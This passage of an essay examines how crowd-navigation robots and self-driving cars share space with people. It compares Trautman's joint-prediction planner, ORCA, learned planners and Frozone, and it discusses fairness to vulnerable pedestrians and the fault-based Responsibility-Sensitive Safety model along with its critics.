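Here d is the distance between two of the parties at one moment, and ∏ multiplies the brackets for every pair at every moment. h sets how far apart the parties try to stay, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they try. Trautman set h to the closest distance at which pedestrians pass one another and α between 0.9 and 0.99. If α is 0.99, an outcome's weight falls to a hundredth when two parties occupy the same spot at one moment, but only to 99 per cent when they are 3h apart.

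The program can't calculate the result exactly, so it draws many random combinations of paths, one path for each party, and weights each combination by ψ. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination and then replans.

The earlier example of a 0.8-metre gap between two people shows what this changes. Suppose the robot is heading for the middle of the gap, and consider only the moment it arrives. Let α be 0.99 and h be 0.5 metres. The standard deviation of sideways position is 0.3 metres for each person and 0.6 metres for the robot around its straight line. The score of an outcome is ψ for all three pairs, multiplied by the likelihood of the sideways movements relative to no movement.

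| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Robot goes through the middle, nobody moves | 0.06 |
| Robot goes through, each person moves 10 cm | 0.12 |
| Robot goes through, each person moves 20 cm | 0.16 |
| Robot goes through, each person moves 30 cm | 0.14 |
| Robot goes round the pair, nobody moves | 0.09 |

A planner that uses independent prediction assumes the people will stay where they are, so it compares only the two outcomes in which nobody moves, and it goes round them. A joint planner also considers outcomes in which people step aside. It finds that in the most likely outcome each person moves about 20 centimetres, so it heads for the middle.

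Acting on the most likely outcome is not always safe. When two people walk straight at each other, they are equally likely to pass on the left or on the right. A robot that picks one side may pick the same side as the person, and the method puts no limit on the chance of that. Trautman and colleagues also acknowledge that the method assumes a correct forecast of people's behaviour, an assumption they presume is untrue.

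Before the dining-hall trial, Trautman tested the method on ten crossings from a video of people outside a university building in Zurich. In each, a pedestrian had walked through a crowd, and the planner had to find a route between the same two points. The joint planner's routes were about 2 per cent shorter than the pedestrians' on average, and the independent planner's were about 9 per cent longer than the joint planner's. But the crowd in the video had made way for a person, so the joint planner's ability to anticipate this doesn't show whether people would make way for a robot.

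### Three ways to assign priority

Trautman describes three ways to model the crowd, and each gives priority to someone different.

| What the planner forecasts | Who has priority | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| People's paths, whatever the robot does | People | Waits for an opening or goes round |
| People's paths, given the path the robot has chosen | The robot | Goes where it likes and counts on others to move |
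| The paths of people and robot together | Neither | Adjusts, and counts on others to adjust too |

Giving people priority sounds considerate, but in the dining hall it led to unsafe runs three times as often as the best joint planner.

Trautman rejects giving the robot priority because that assumes the robot can control the crowd. He expects the result to be an "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous robot. It is dangerous if people sometimes fail to move. Even if it perfectly predicted a timid crowd and never touched anyone, it would still be obnoxious, because people would have to keep getting out of its way.

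The formula for ψ in his own model treats the robot and the people alike, but their forecasts may differ. If the robot and one person are walking straight at each other, the most likely outcome is that they share the sidestep in proportion to the variances of their forecasts. With the standard deviations used above, the robot makes 80 per cent of the sidestep. If designers reduced the standard deviation of the robot's forecast to 10 centimetres, the person would have to make 90 per cent.

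Designers set part of this spread themselves. Trautman suggests that a robot delivering plates in a busy cafeteria can tolerate an error of about half a metre at its destination, while a robot arm riveting an aircraft wing needs much more precision. A designer who demanded too much precision from a delivery robot could unintentionally give it priority over people.

Trautman and Patel call the spread of a person's forecast her "flexibility", which they define as her willingness to compromise about where she is going. They object to a fixed h because it sets in advance how far people will give way, and they replace ψ with a term calculated from the forecasts alone. But a forecast may be wide only because the planner can't predict what someone will do. If one person's forecast has three times the spread of her neighbour's, the planner will predict that she steps roughly nine times as far as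 her neighbour.

### When someone does not yield

A joint planner initially forecasts that people will yield, but it can revise that forecast. As the robot approaches a person who keeps to her line, she has less time to move, and the forecast narrows around her current course. Suppose the spread for each person in the example has shrunk from 30 centimetres to 5. The most likely sidestep is then only about one centimetre. The best score for going through the middle falls to 0.06, below the 0.09 for going round, so the robot goes round if it still has room to turn. Trautman reports that his robot manoeuvred round unyielding people in the dining hall.

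This makes joint prediction much less presumptuous than giving the robot priority. Still, the robot has to approach someone to find out whether she will move. Trautman's robot was slow enough to stop almost at once. But if a robot and a pedestrian each walk towards the other at 1.5 metres per second, the gap closes by three metres every second, which leaves the robot little time to learn that she isn't going to move.

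Simulations can hide this problem. Trautman and Patel report that a version of the older method had no collisions among simulated pedestrians, which they attribute to the simulated people being "overly flexible". They then tested it on 181 stretches of about ten metres from the Zurich video, each time removing one pedestrian and giving the planner that person's start and end points. The other people in the video could not react to the robot, and in 17 per cent of runs the older method brought it closer to one of them than any two people in the recording had come to each other. Their new planner did so in 5 per cent of runs.

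In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, every planner hit simulated people who ignored the robot, but none hit people who reacted to it. Real crowds probably fall between these two cases. Most people will dodge a robot they have noticed, though Zhu and colleagues point out that pedestrians may overlook a small one.

### Splitting the avoidance, learning it or keeping away

Under reciprocal velocity obstacles, the idea behind the ORCA planner, two parties on a collision course each make half of the change in velocity that would prevent the collision. When every party is a robot following this rule, they are certain not to collide, and they won't keep dodging to the same side, as people sometimes do in corridors.

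If the other party does nothing, the robot makes only half of the needed correction in the first cycle. It makes half of what remains in each later cycle, so after five cycles (half a second at ten cycles a second) only about 3 per cent is missing. In principle, one pedestrian who does not give way need not cause a collision, as long as the robot measures her movements accurately and has space to turn.

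Trautman found that noisy tracking in the dining hall made the method erratic. The robot sometimes seemed not to respond to a single person walking directly at it, and smoothing the measurements did not help. He considered the method unsafe even with one pedestrian and left it out of the main trial, although he thought a better implementation might work.

Planners that learn by trial and error contain no explicit rule about who gives way. The planner in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* came from earlier work on groups of robots, so it learned among other robots that were also avoiding it. In simulations of a corridor, a supermarket and an airport, a conventional planner froze in 65 to 84 per cent of runs, while the learned planner froze in 5 to 17 per cent.

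That improvement is partly due to how the team counted. Each run was classed as frozen, lost or successful, so a run in which the robot got lost could not also count as frozen. With the learned planner, the robot got lost in 63 to 86 per cent of runs, often because the crowd hid the landmarks it needed. When the team added a routine to help the robot work out where it was, it reached its goal in 61 to 68 per cent of runs and froze in 3 to 28 per cent. The paper also describes a trial in a real canteen at mealtime but gives no figures for it.

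In *Frozone*, the robot is responsible for avoiding people. It identifies the pedestrians who are getting closer, predicts where they will be a moment later, and draws a boundary around those positions. If the robot is about to enter that area, it turns by the smallest angle that keeps it outside, which often takes it behind the nearest person. This keeps the space in front of people clear, so they don't have to slow down.

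In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked up to the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. Frozone never froze, but three other planners froze every time. One of the three was the learned planner that had seldom frozen in the simulated airport, so a freezing rate depends heavily on the test. With 15 pedestrians in a corridor, Frozone reached its goal without a collision in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 10 to 40 per cent for the others.

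Frozone switches to that same learned planner when it detects more than one person per square metre. Its considerate rule therefore no longer applies in the densest crowds, where the robot most needs people to move. Real-world tests were easier, according to the paper, because people generally cooperate in avoiding robots.

Newer planners combine these approaches. *Finding the Easy Way Through* (Probst, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that assumes people will generally cooperate when it estimates collision risk, and uses that estimate to steer towards gaps well in advance. In simulated crowds, the planner gave people more space and reduced collisions, though its paths were usually slightly longer.

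Zhu and colleagues' robot follows groups of pedestrians, who open the way for it. Their program scores nearby groups by how well their speed, direction and position match the robot's, and it learns to follow a suitable one. When people ignored the robot, following a group eliminated timeouts but slightly increased collisions. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) plan a robot's whole tour, choosing the order of its stops and its route to avoid predicted congestion.

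The robot in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* is trained with a penalty for entering people's personal space, and the penalty shrinks as more people gather around it. People similarly accept less personal space from each other in a packed lift. But the pedestrians in this simulation follow fixed rules, so the robot's success can't show whether real people would accept the same from a machine. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists as future work the problem of reasoning about how a robot's actions influence the people around it.

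### Four people who might not step aside

A robot that relies on people to make way works only if they do. Its owner also needs two moral claims to be true: that it is fair to expect this of people, and that the robot has some claim to the space. The dining-hall trial gives some support to the assumption that people will make way, at least when they are having lunch at a university, but it can't support the moral claims.

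A blind man with a cane may not know the robot is there. If he keeps a steady course, the planner treats him like someone who has decided not to yield, so it should eventually send the robot around him. That is the right result, but it comes late, and a margin based on how closely sighted people pass one another may leave no room for his cane. If the robot hits him, its owner can't blame him for not stepping aside.

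A small child may stop, turn back or run up to the robot for a closer look, so a forecast of her path should cover a wide range of possibilities. Under Trautman and Patel's definition, that wide range makes her flexible, and the planner would rely on her to do much of the avoiding. Most parents would want the robot to do it instead.

A woman in a wheelchair may see the robot and be willing to let it pass, but an ordinary wheelchair can't move sideways. To move 20 centimetres aside, she has to stop, turn and roll, perhaps towards a kerb. A planner that has learned only from people on foot will treat this as an easy movement. If it splits the avoidance distance equally between them, she has to make far more than half of the effort.

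These three cases are reasons not to expect the same of everyone, but they don't show that nobody should make way. Most people can take a small step with almost no trouble, and we think it rude when someone refuses to do so for someone else.

Some people may refuse to make way for a robot. One diner at Caltech kept stepping in front of Trautman's robot for fun. If he had done this to a woman carrying her lunch, she could have complained that he was keeping her from her table. The robot didn't want to get anywhere, so if he wronged anyone, it was the people who needed it to get across, and how much he wronged them depends on what they needed it for. People have a strong reason to move for a robot taking blood to an operating theatre, but hardly any to move for one advertising ice cream. They have a particularly good reason to make way for a guide robot, because its blind user has as much right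 to the corridor as everyone else in it.

A machine's claim to shared space therefore comes from the people it serves. The joint model doesn't account for this, and gives the ice-cream robot and the blood robot equal claims if their forecasts are equally uncertain.

Refusal also creates a practical problem, because if robots always go round people who stand firm, more people may learn to do so, and in a dense crowd the robot will have to wait again. Designers could discourage this by making robots a little frightening, but then people would be moving out of fear. A forecast based only on how people move doesn't show whether they moved out of fear or courtesy. If a robot pushed harder and more people jumped aside, a planner that learned from their movements would plan for even more room next time. Its predictions might be very accurate even though nobody had agreed to make way.

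### What a pedestrian gets in return

Relying on people to make way would be acceptable if operators could get their consent. The Caltech team put signs at the doors, so diners who disliked the robot could in theory eat elsewhere. On a pavement, people can decline only by staying off the street. A robot can't ask everyone in a crowd for permission, but it can ask when it gets stuck, as the museum guide robot did for its blind users. Someone who hears the request can move, refuse or explain why she can't. A robot that edges towards her until she moves gives her much less choice.

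Where individual consent is impractical, reciprocity might take its place. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from each person's right not to be put at risk by others, unless something overrides it. If nothing could override that right, hardly anyone could act, which is the paralysis objection. Hansson answers that people can exchange risks. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. He accepts imposing a risk on someone only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

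Making way for other pedestrians fits this account well. I step aside for you today, and someone else steps aside for me tomorrow. A robot with a joint planner also steps aside, but this only reduces an inconvenience that its owner created by sending it there. The same is true when a person steps aside, but the exchange between people stays roughly even because each of them can be in only one place at a time, while a company with 100 robots can be in 100 places.

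Suppose each robot passes 3,000 people a day and delays each of them by half a second. Each robot would then take up 25 minutes of other people's time a day, and the fleet would take up almost 42 hours. No single pedestrian would notice the delay, but together they would be doing the company a large favour. Trautman writes that "by capitalizing on human cooperation, robots can shape the future to their benefit", though in practice the benefit goes to whoever the robot works for.

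The pedestrian must therefore benefit in some other way. In a hospital, she may be a patient who gets her medicine sooner. On a city street, she may get cheaper deliveries. If she never orders anything, the city could charge operators for using the pavement and spend the money on repairing it. Hansson's condition applies to each person, so a benefit to the average resident isn't enough. A wheelchair user who has to back up for robots every day needs a larger benefit than someone who takes a half-step aside. It would be better if robots always gave way to her.

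Operators could also rely less on people to make way by programming a robot to do nearly all of the sidestepping itself and sending it out when the streets are quiet. Such a robot would wait more often in a crowd, so some of the freezing would return. Sidestepping would also not help at the 0.8-metre gap, because the robot's own movements cannot widen it. A robot guiding a blind person to a train has good reason to ask the two people to move, while one carrying a parcel can usually wait.

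## Counting only the collisions the robot is to blame for

A collision limit covers every collision the robot might be in, including those that only someone else's recklessness could cause. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose a narrower aim called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company. RSS requires a car never to cause a collision, given stated assumptions about how other people may reasonably behave, rather than to keep the probability of a collision below a fixed number.

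"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for counting only the collisions the robot is to blame for, using its own version of the paralysis objection. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. A rule that demanded such a guarantee would amount to "staying in the parking lot". Human drivers can leave the parking lot because the law imposes only a duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions but lets drivers assume that others won't do the worst thing physically possible. RSS is an attempt to quantify that duty.

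### The safe following distance

The simplest case is one car behind another in a single lane. The front car may brake suddenly, and the rear car needs time to react. Let v₁ be the rear car's speed, v₂ the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. Let a be the assumed maximum acceleration of the rear car before it reacts, b the assumed minimum braking it then applies, and B the assumed maximum braking of the front car.

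During the response time, the rear car travels at most v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ. It then needs (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) to stop. The front car travels at least v₂²/(2B) before it stops. Because B is larger than b, the gap between them is smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. The rear car therefore needs a starting gap of

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative.

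Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared and b is 5. If B is 10, the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 20 = 34 metres

The result depends heavily on B:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21 m |
| 8 m/s² | 29 m |
| 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| No limit | 54 m |

If B has no limit, the rear car has to treat the moving car in front as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would keep traffic from flowing normally.

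When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than a until the response time is over, then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Each dangerous period begins from a safe gap, so it ends without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends the model to cars that leave some of the driving to remote computers. If sending data to those computers and back raised the response time in the example from half a second to one second, the safe distance would grow from 34 to 49 metres.

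The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. Suppose designers set B at 6, the rear car follows at 21 metres, and the front car brakes at 10. In the formula's worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 42 kilometres an hour. Under RSS, the front car is responsible because it braked harder than the rear car had to allow for.

### How RSS prevents freezing

Suppose a man is waiting at a crossing with the light against him, and the planner estimates a 2 per cent chance that he will dash out too late for the car to stop. A 1 per cent limit on collision risk would forbid the car to drive past at normal speed, but RSS would allow it because the car has priority and can assume, regardless of the 2 per cent estimate, that he will stay on the pavement.

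Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets the car ignore the chance that a pedestrian will recklessly step into the road only until he does so. If he steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must stop, because right of way is "given, not taken". The car must also brake or swerve to avoid a collision that would be his fault, if it can do so without causing another.

RSS also avoids many situations in which a planner finds no acceptable option. The car works out its duty towards each nearby road user separately. On a road, these duties are limits on its acceleration, so it can meet all of them by obeying the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the duties to make this possible. A car that also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind might have to brake and accelerate at the same time, so they left that duty out. The driver behind is normally to blame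 for running into a car that brakes.

A car that follows the rules never causes a collision, so in theory it could obey a zero-risk rule against causing one. In practice, its sensors may fail, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still need a risk threshold for the car's own mistakes, even though they don't count collisions caused by other people's recklessness. They aim for no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, that would allow one death about every 1,000 days.

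### What the car must expect of other people

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers issued the technical standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 to guide assumptions of this kind, whether or not a developer uses RSS. IEEE (2022) calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several driving situations, the standard lists the features of other people's movement that developers must make assumptions about. For a pedestrian crossing the road, these include her top speed, how sharply she may turn and how long she may take to react. She may be crossing against the signal, so behaviour can be reasonably foreseeable even when it is illegal.

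Developers still need values for these limits, and the evidence varies widely. In the studies that IEEE reviewed, the fastest walkers in one laboratory reached 1.8 metres per second. One study of people crossing illegally gives a maximum of 4.6, and another entry gives 12.4, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. In two seconds, a pedestrian would cover 3.6 metres at the lowest of these speeds and almost 25 at the highest, so a car that allowed for the highest could hardly drive past a busy pavement.

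*Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) takes limits for four situations from recordings of real traffic. This bases the assumptions on what people do, but somebody must still decide how rare a behaviour has to be before a car may ignore it. If designers ignore anything that fewer than one person in 10,000 does, a car that passes 10,000 people a day would meet about one of these exceptions daily, though few would lead to a crash.

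The standard applies only to road vehicles. It doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction, according to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, and compliance doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The Cruise taxi that lost track of the woman underneath it had the kind of problem the standard leaves out.

### Fault and intention

As a moral view, RSS implies that a constraint against harming people is a constraint against wronging them, and that the robot does not wrong anyone when someone else causes a collision. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the model as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, with society deciding where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

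Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* includes a case that supports part of this view. Three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck that can't stop in time. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man is walking. Kauppinen thinks she should not steer towards him, even to save three people. The students created the danger, so making them bear it would not wrong them.

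The doctrine of double effect also narrows a constraint enough for ordinary drivers to obey it, but by exempting unintended harm. A driver who runs someone over while texting didn't intend to, so a ban on intended harm doesn't cover her, but a ban on causing harm through fault does. A man who hates jaywalkers might drive past bars at closing time, hoping that one will step out too late for him to stop. If he keeps every required distance and brakes when he should, his driving complies with RSS, though his aim, at least, can violate a constraint on intention.

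Designers have a practical reason to judge collisions by fault rather than intention. They can check a car's speed and braking against its records, but it is unclear what it would mean for a planner to intend a collision. Fault doesn't settle who should bear a risk, however. Kauppinen discusses Jeff McMahan's case of a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through sheer bad luck and veers towards a pedestrian. McMahan, a philosopher, holds that the pedestrian may kill the driver to save herself, because he chose an activity that he knew could endanger others. This verdict is controversial, and McMahan accepts that the driver's care partly excuses him. Still, the case shows that a person who is not at fault can be in a different moral position from a bystander.

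The same is true of a company that sends out a robot. Kauppinen concludes that designers should by default place more of the risk on a self-driving car's user than on an innocent outsider. A delivery robot has no passengers to bear the risk, but its operator could agree to pay for injuries without making the victim prove fault.

RSS can also wrongly assign fault to the other party when the robot isn't at fault. Under its rules, an agent is responsible for a collision if it didn't make the proper response, so a four-year-old who runs into the road could be responsible for being hit, although nobody would hold her morally responsible. On Kauppinen's account, people become liable to harm by voluntarily doing something they could foresee was risky, which a small child may be unable to do. He also doubts that AI systems can judge responsibility as well as people can, and sees this as a reason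 to restrict self-driving vehicles where they would often have to deal with pedestrians and human drivers.

### Victims without a culprit

A crash can injure people, including the robot's own passengers, even when the robot is not at fault. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that it has twice as many crashes as human drivers do, all of them the fault of the drivers behind. RSS would do little to prevent this. If the braking limit B is 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as an ordinary car can brake on a dry road, the front car could brake sharply for no reason and stay within the limit.

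Koopman also warns that if a company counts only the crashes it caused, it has less incentive to avoid those caused by other people's mistakes. He cites a crash in which a robotaxi turned in front of a speeding car, and someone in each vehicle was injured. The company said the other driver was mostly at fault.

Some collisions have no clear culprit even under RSS. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind hits that vehicle. The second driver was entitled to assume that the first was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The first driver wasn't, but hit nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility may be unclear here. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds that delays can cause two cars to calculate different times for when the danger began, and RSS can't be used to assign blame without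 that time.

Whether a robot is judged to blame for a collision can depend on when the assessment begins. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman reports Waymo's defence that the child appeared suddenly and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. He replies that this defence considers only how well the car reacted once the child was visible, and that a careful driver would have expected children to run out there and slowed down beforehand.

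The same question applies to RSS, although Waymo's defence doesn't rely on it. RSS rules require care where the view is blocked, yet they let a car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't jump into the road. Designers can vary such assumptions by place, and a school at drop-off time calls for a more cautious one. With a half-second response and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car needs 11 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour but less than 4 from 15. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is also examining the crash and has not yet determined its probable cause.

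Defenders of RSS can reply that it already requires a car to avoid collisions caused by other people's mistakes when it can do so safely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. That is a good reason to want people to follow them, but the guarantee doesn't hold when someone breaks them.

A better reply is that fault need not be the only test. Koopman and Widen list avoiding negligent driving as one of several criteria, alongside doing no worse than human drivers overall and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* instead gives less weight to the risk faced by someone responsible for the danger. If a cyclist runs a red light, the planner might reduce that weight by 40 per cent, but its designers never let the weight fall to zero, because the planner would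 then disregard any harm to her. They also hold that motorists have a special responsibility to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

### Right of way in a crowded hall

RSS works best where people already know who should give way. Roads have lanes, signals and priority rules, but halls have few equivalents. Engineers Australia's *Pedestrian robot goes with the flow* (2017), about a robot built at MIT, lists some hallway habits: people keep to one side, pass on the other, leave some distance and are ready to weave. These habits don't settle whether a robot or a group of friends chatting in the middle of the floor should move, or who is at fault if a woman steps back to take a photograph and falls over the robot.

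For places without lanes, such as car parks and residential streets, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bound how quickly each party can change speed and direction. On residential streets, they also give pedestrians priority. Designers could do the same throughout a hall.

For someone standing still, they assume a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. That person could move 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while stopping, so a vehicle must be able to stop before it comes within half a metre of them. A robot moving at one metre per second, with the brakes and reaction time used earlier to illustrate passive safety, would need to keep about 1.2 metres away. Passive safety required 2.5 metres because it allowed for a person who kept walking towards the robot.

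Counting only the collisions the robot is to blame for would let it use some gaps that a collision limit rules out. If two people are standing two metres apart, a robot 60 centimetres wide can plan to pass between them, even if it will take three seconds to get there. But it needs at least 1.6 metres between their centres, and in a crowd of one person per square metre most gaps are narrower. RSS doesn't let the robot assume that people will make room, so it would probably freeze there. If it has already stopped with people too close in front and behind, it isn't allowed to move towards either of them, which can leave it nowhere to go.

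People in halls often turn round without looking, walk backwards or stop dead to read a message. These things happen at a measurable rate, so they are reasonably foreseeable under IEEE's definition. A planner that allows for all of them will leave the robot little room to move. Designers could allow smaller margins by assuming that people will behave more predictably, but they would then be blaming people for normal behaviour.

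### Who writes the assumptions

Whoever sets the numbers also decides who is to blame in many collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian running down a residential street at 10 kilometres an hour, and say that a car should not enter her path less than about 15 metres ahead of her. Their stated values, however, give only about 5 metres. If a car pulled out 10 metres ahead and she ran into it, the car would be responsible under the 15-metre figure, but she would be responsible under the 5-metre one.

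*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can also assign responsibility badly by blaming a driver whose departure from the proper response benefits other road users. The paper proposes measuring causal responsibility instead, by how much one party's movements reduce another's options. By that measure, a robot that stood in a doorway might bear some responsibility for delaying people, even if it touched nobody.

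Companies have an interest in assumptions under which others are to blame for collisions. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight voting members of the group that maintains IEEE 2846: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. No voting member represents pedestrians, although the group has just completed an amendment that covers more kinds of road user.

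Supporters of RSS reply that companies make such assumptions anyway and should put them in writing. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* argues that blame otherwise depends on subjective interpretation, and presents the model partly as a way to start a discussion. A pedestrians' group can dispute a published reaction time more easily than a number hidden in a company's software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want regulators to set the values.

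In 2022, IEEE could find only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules let an automated car assume that the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared, and a United Nations regulation treats any need to brake harder than 5 metres per second squared as an emergency. Both concern one car following another, and neither covers how pedestrians behave.
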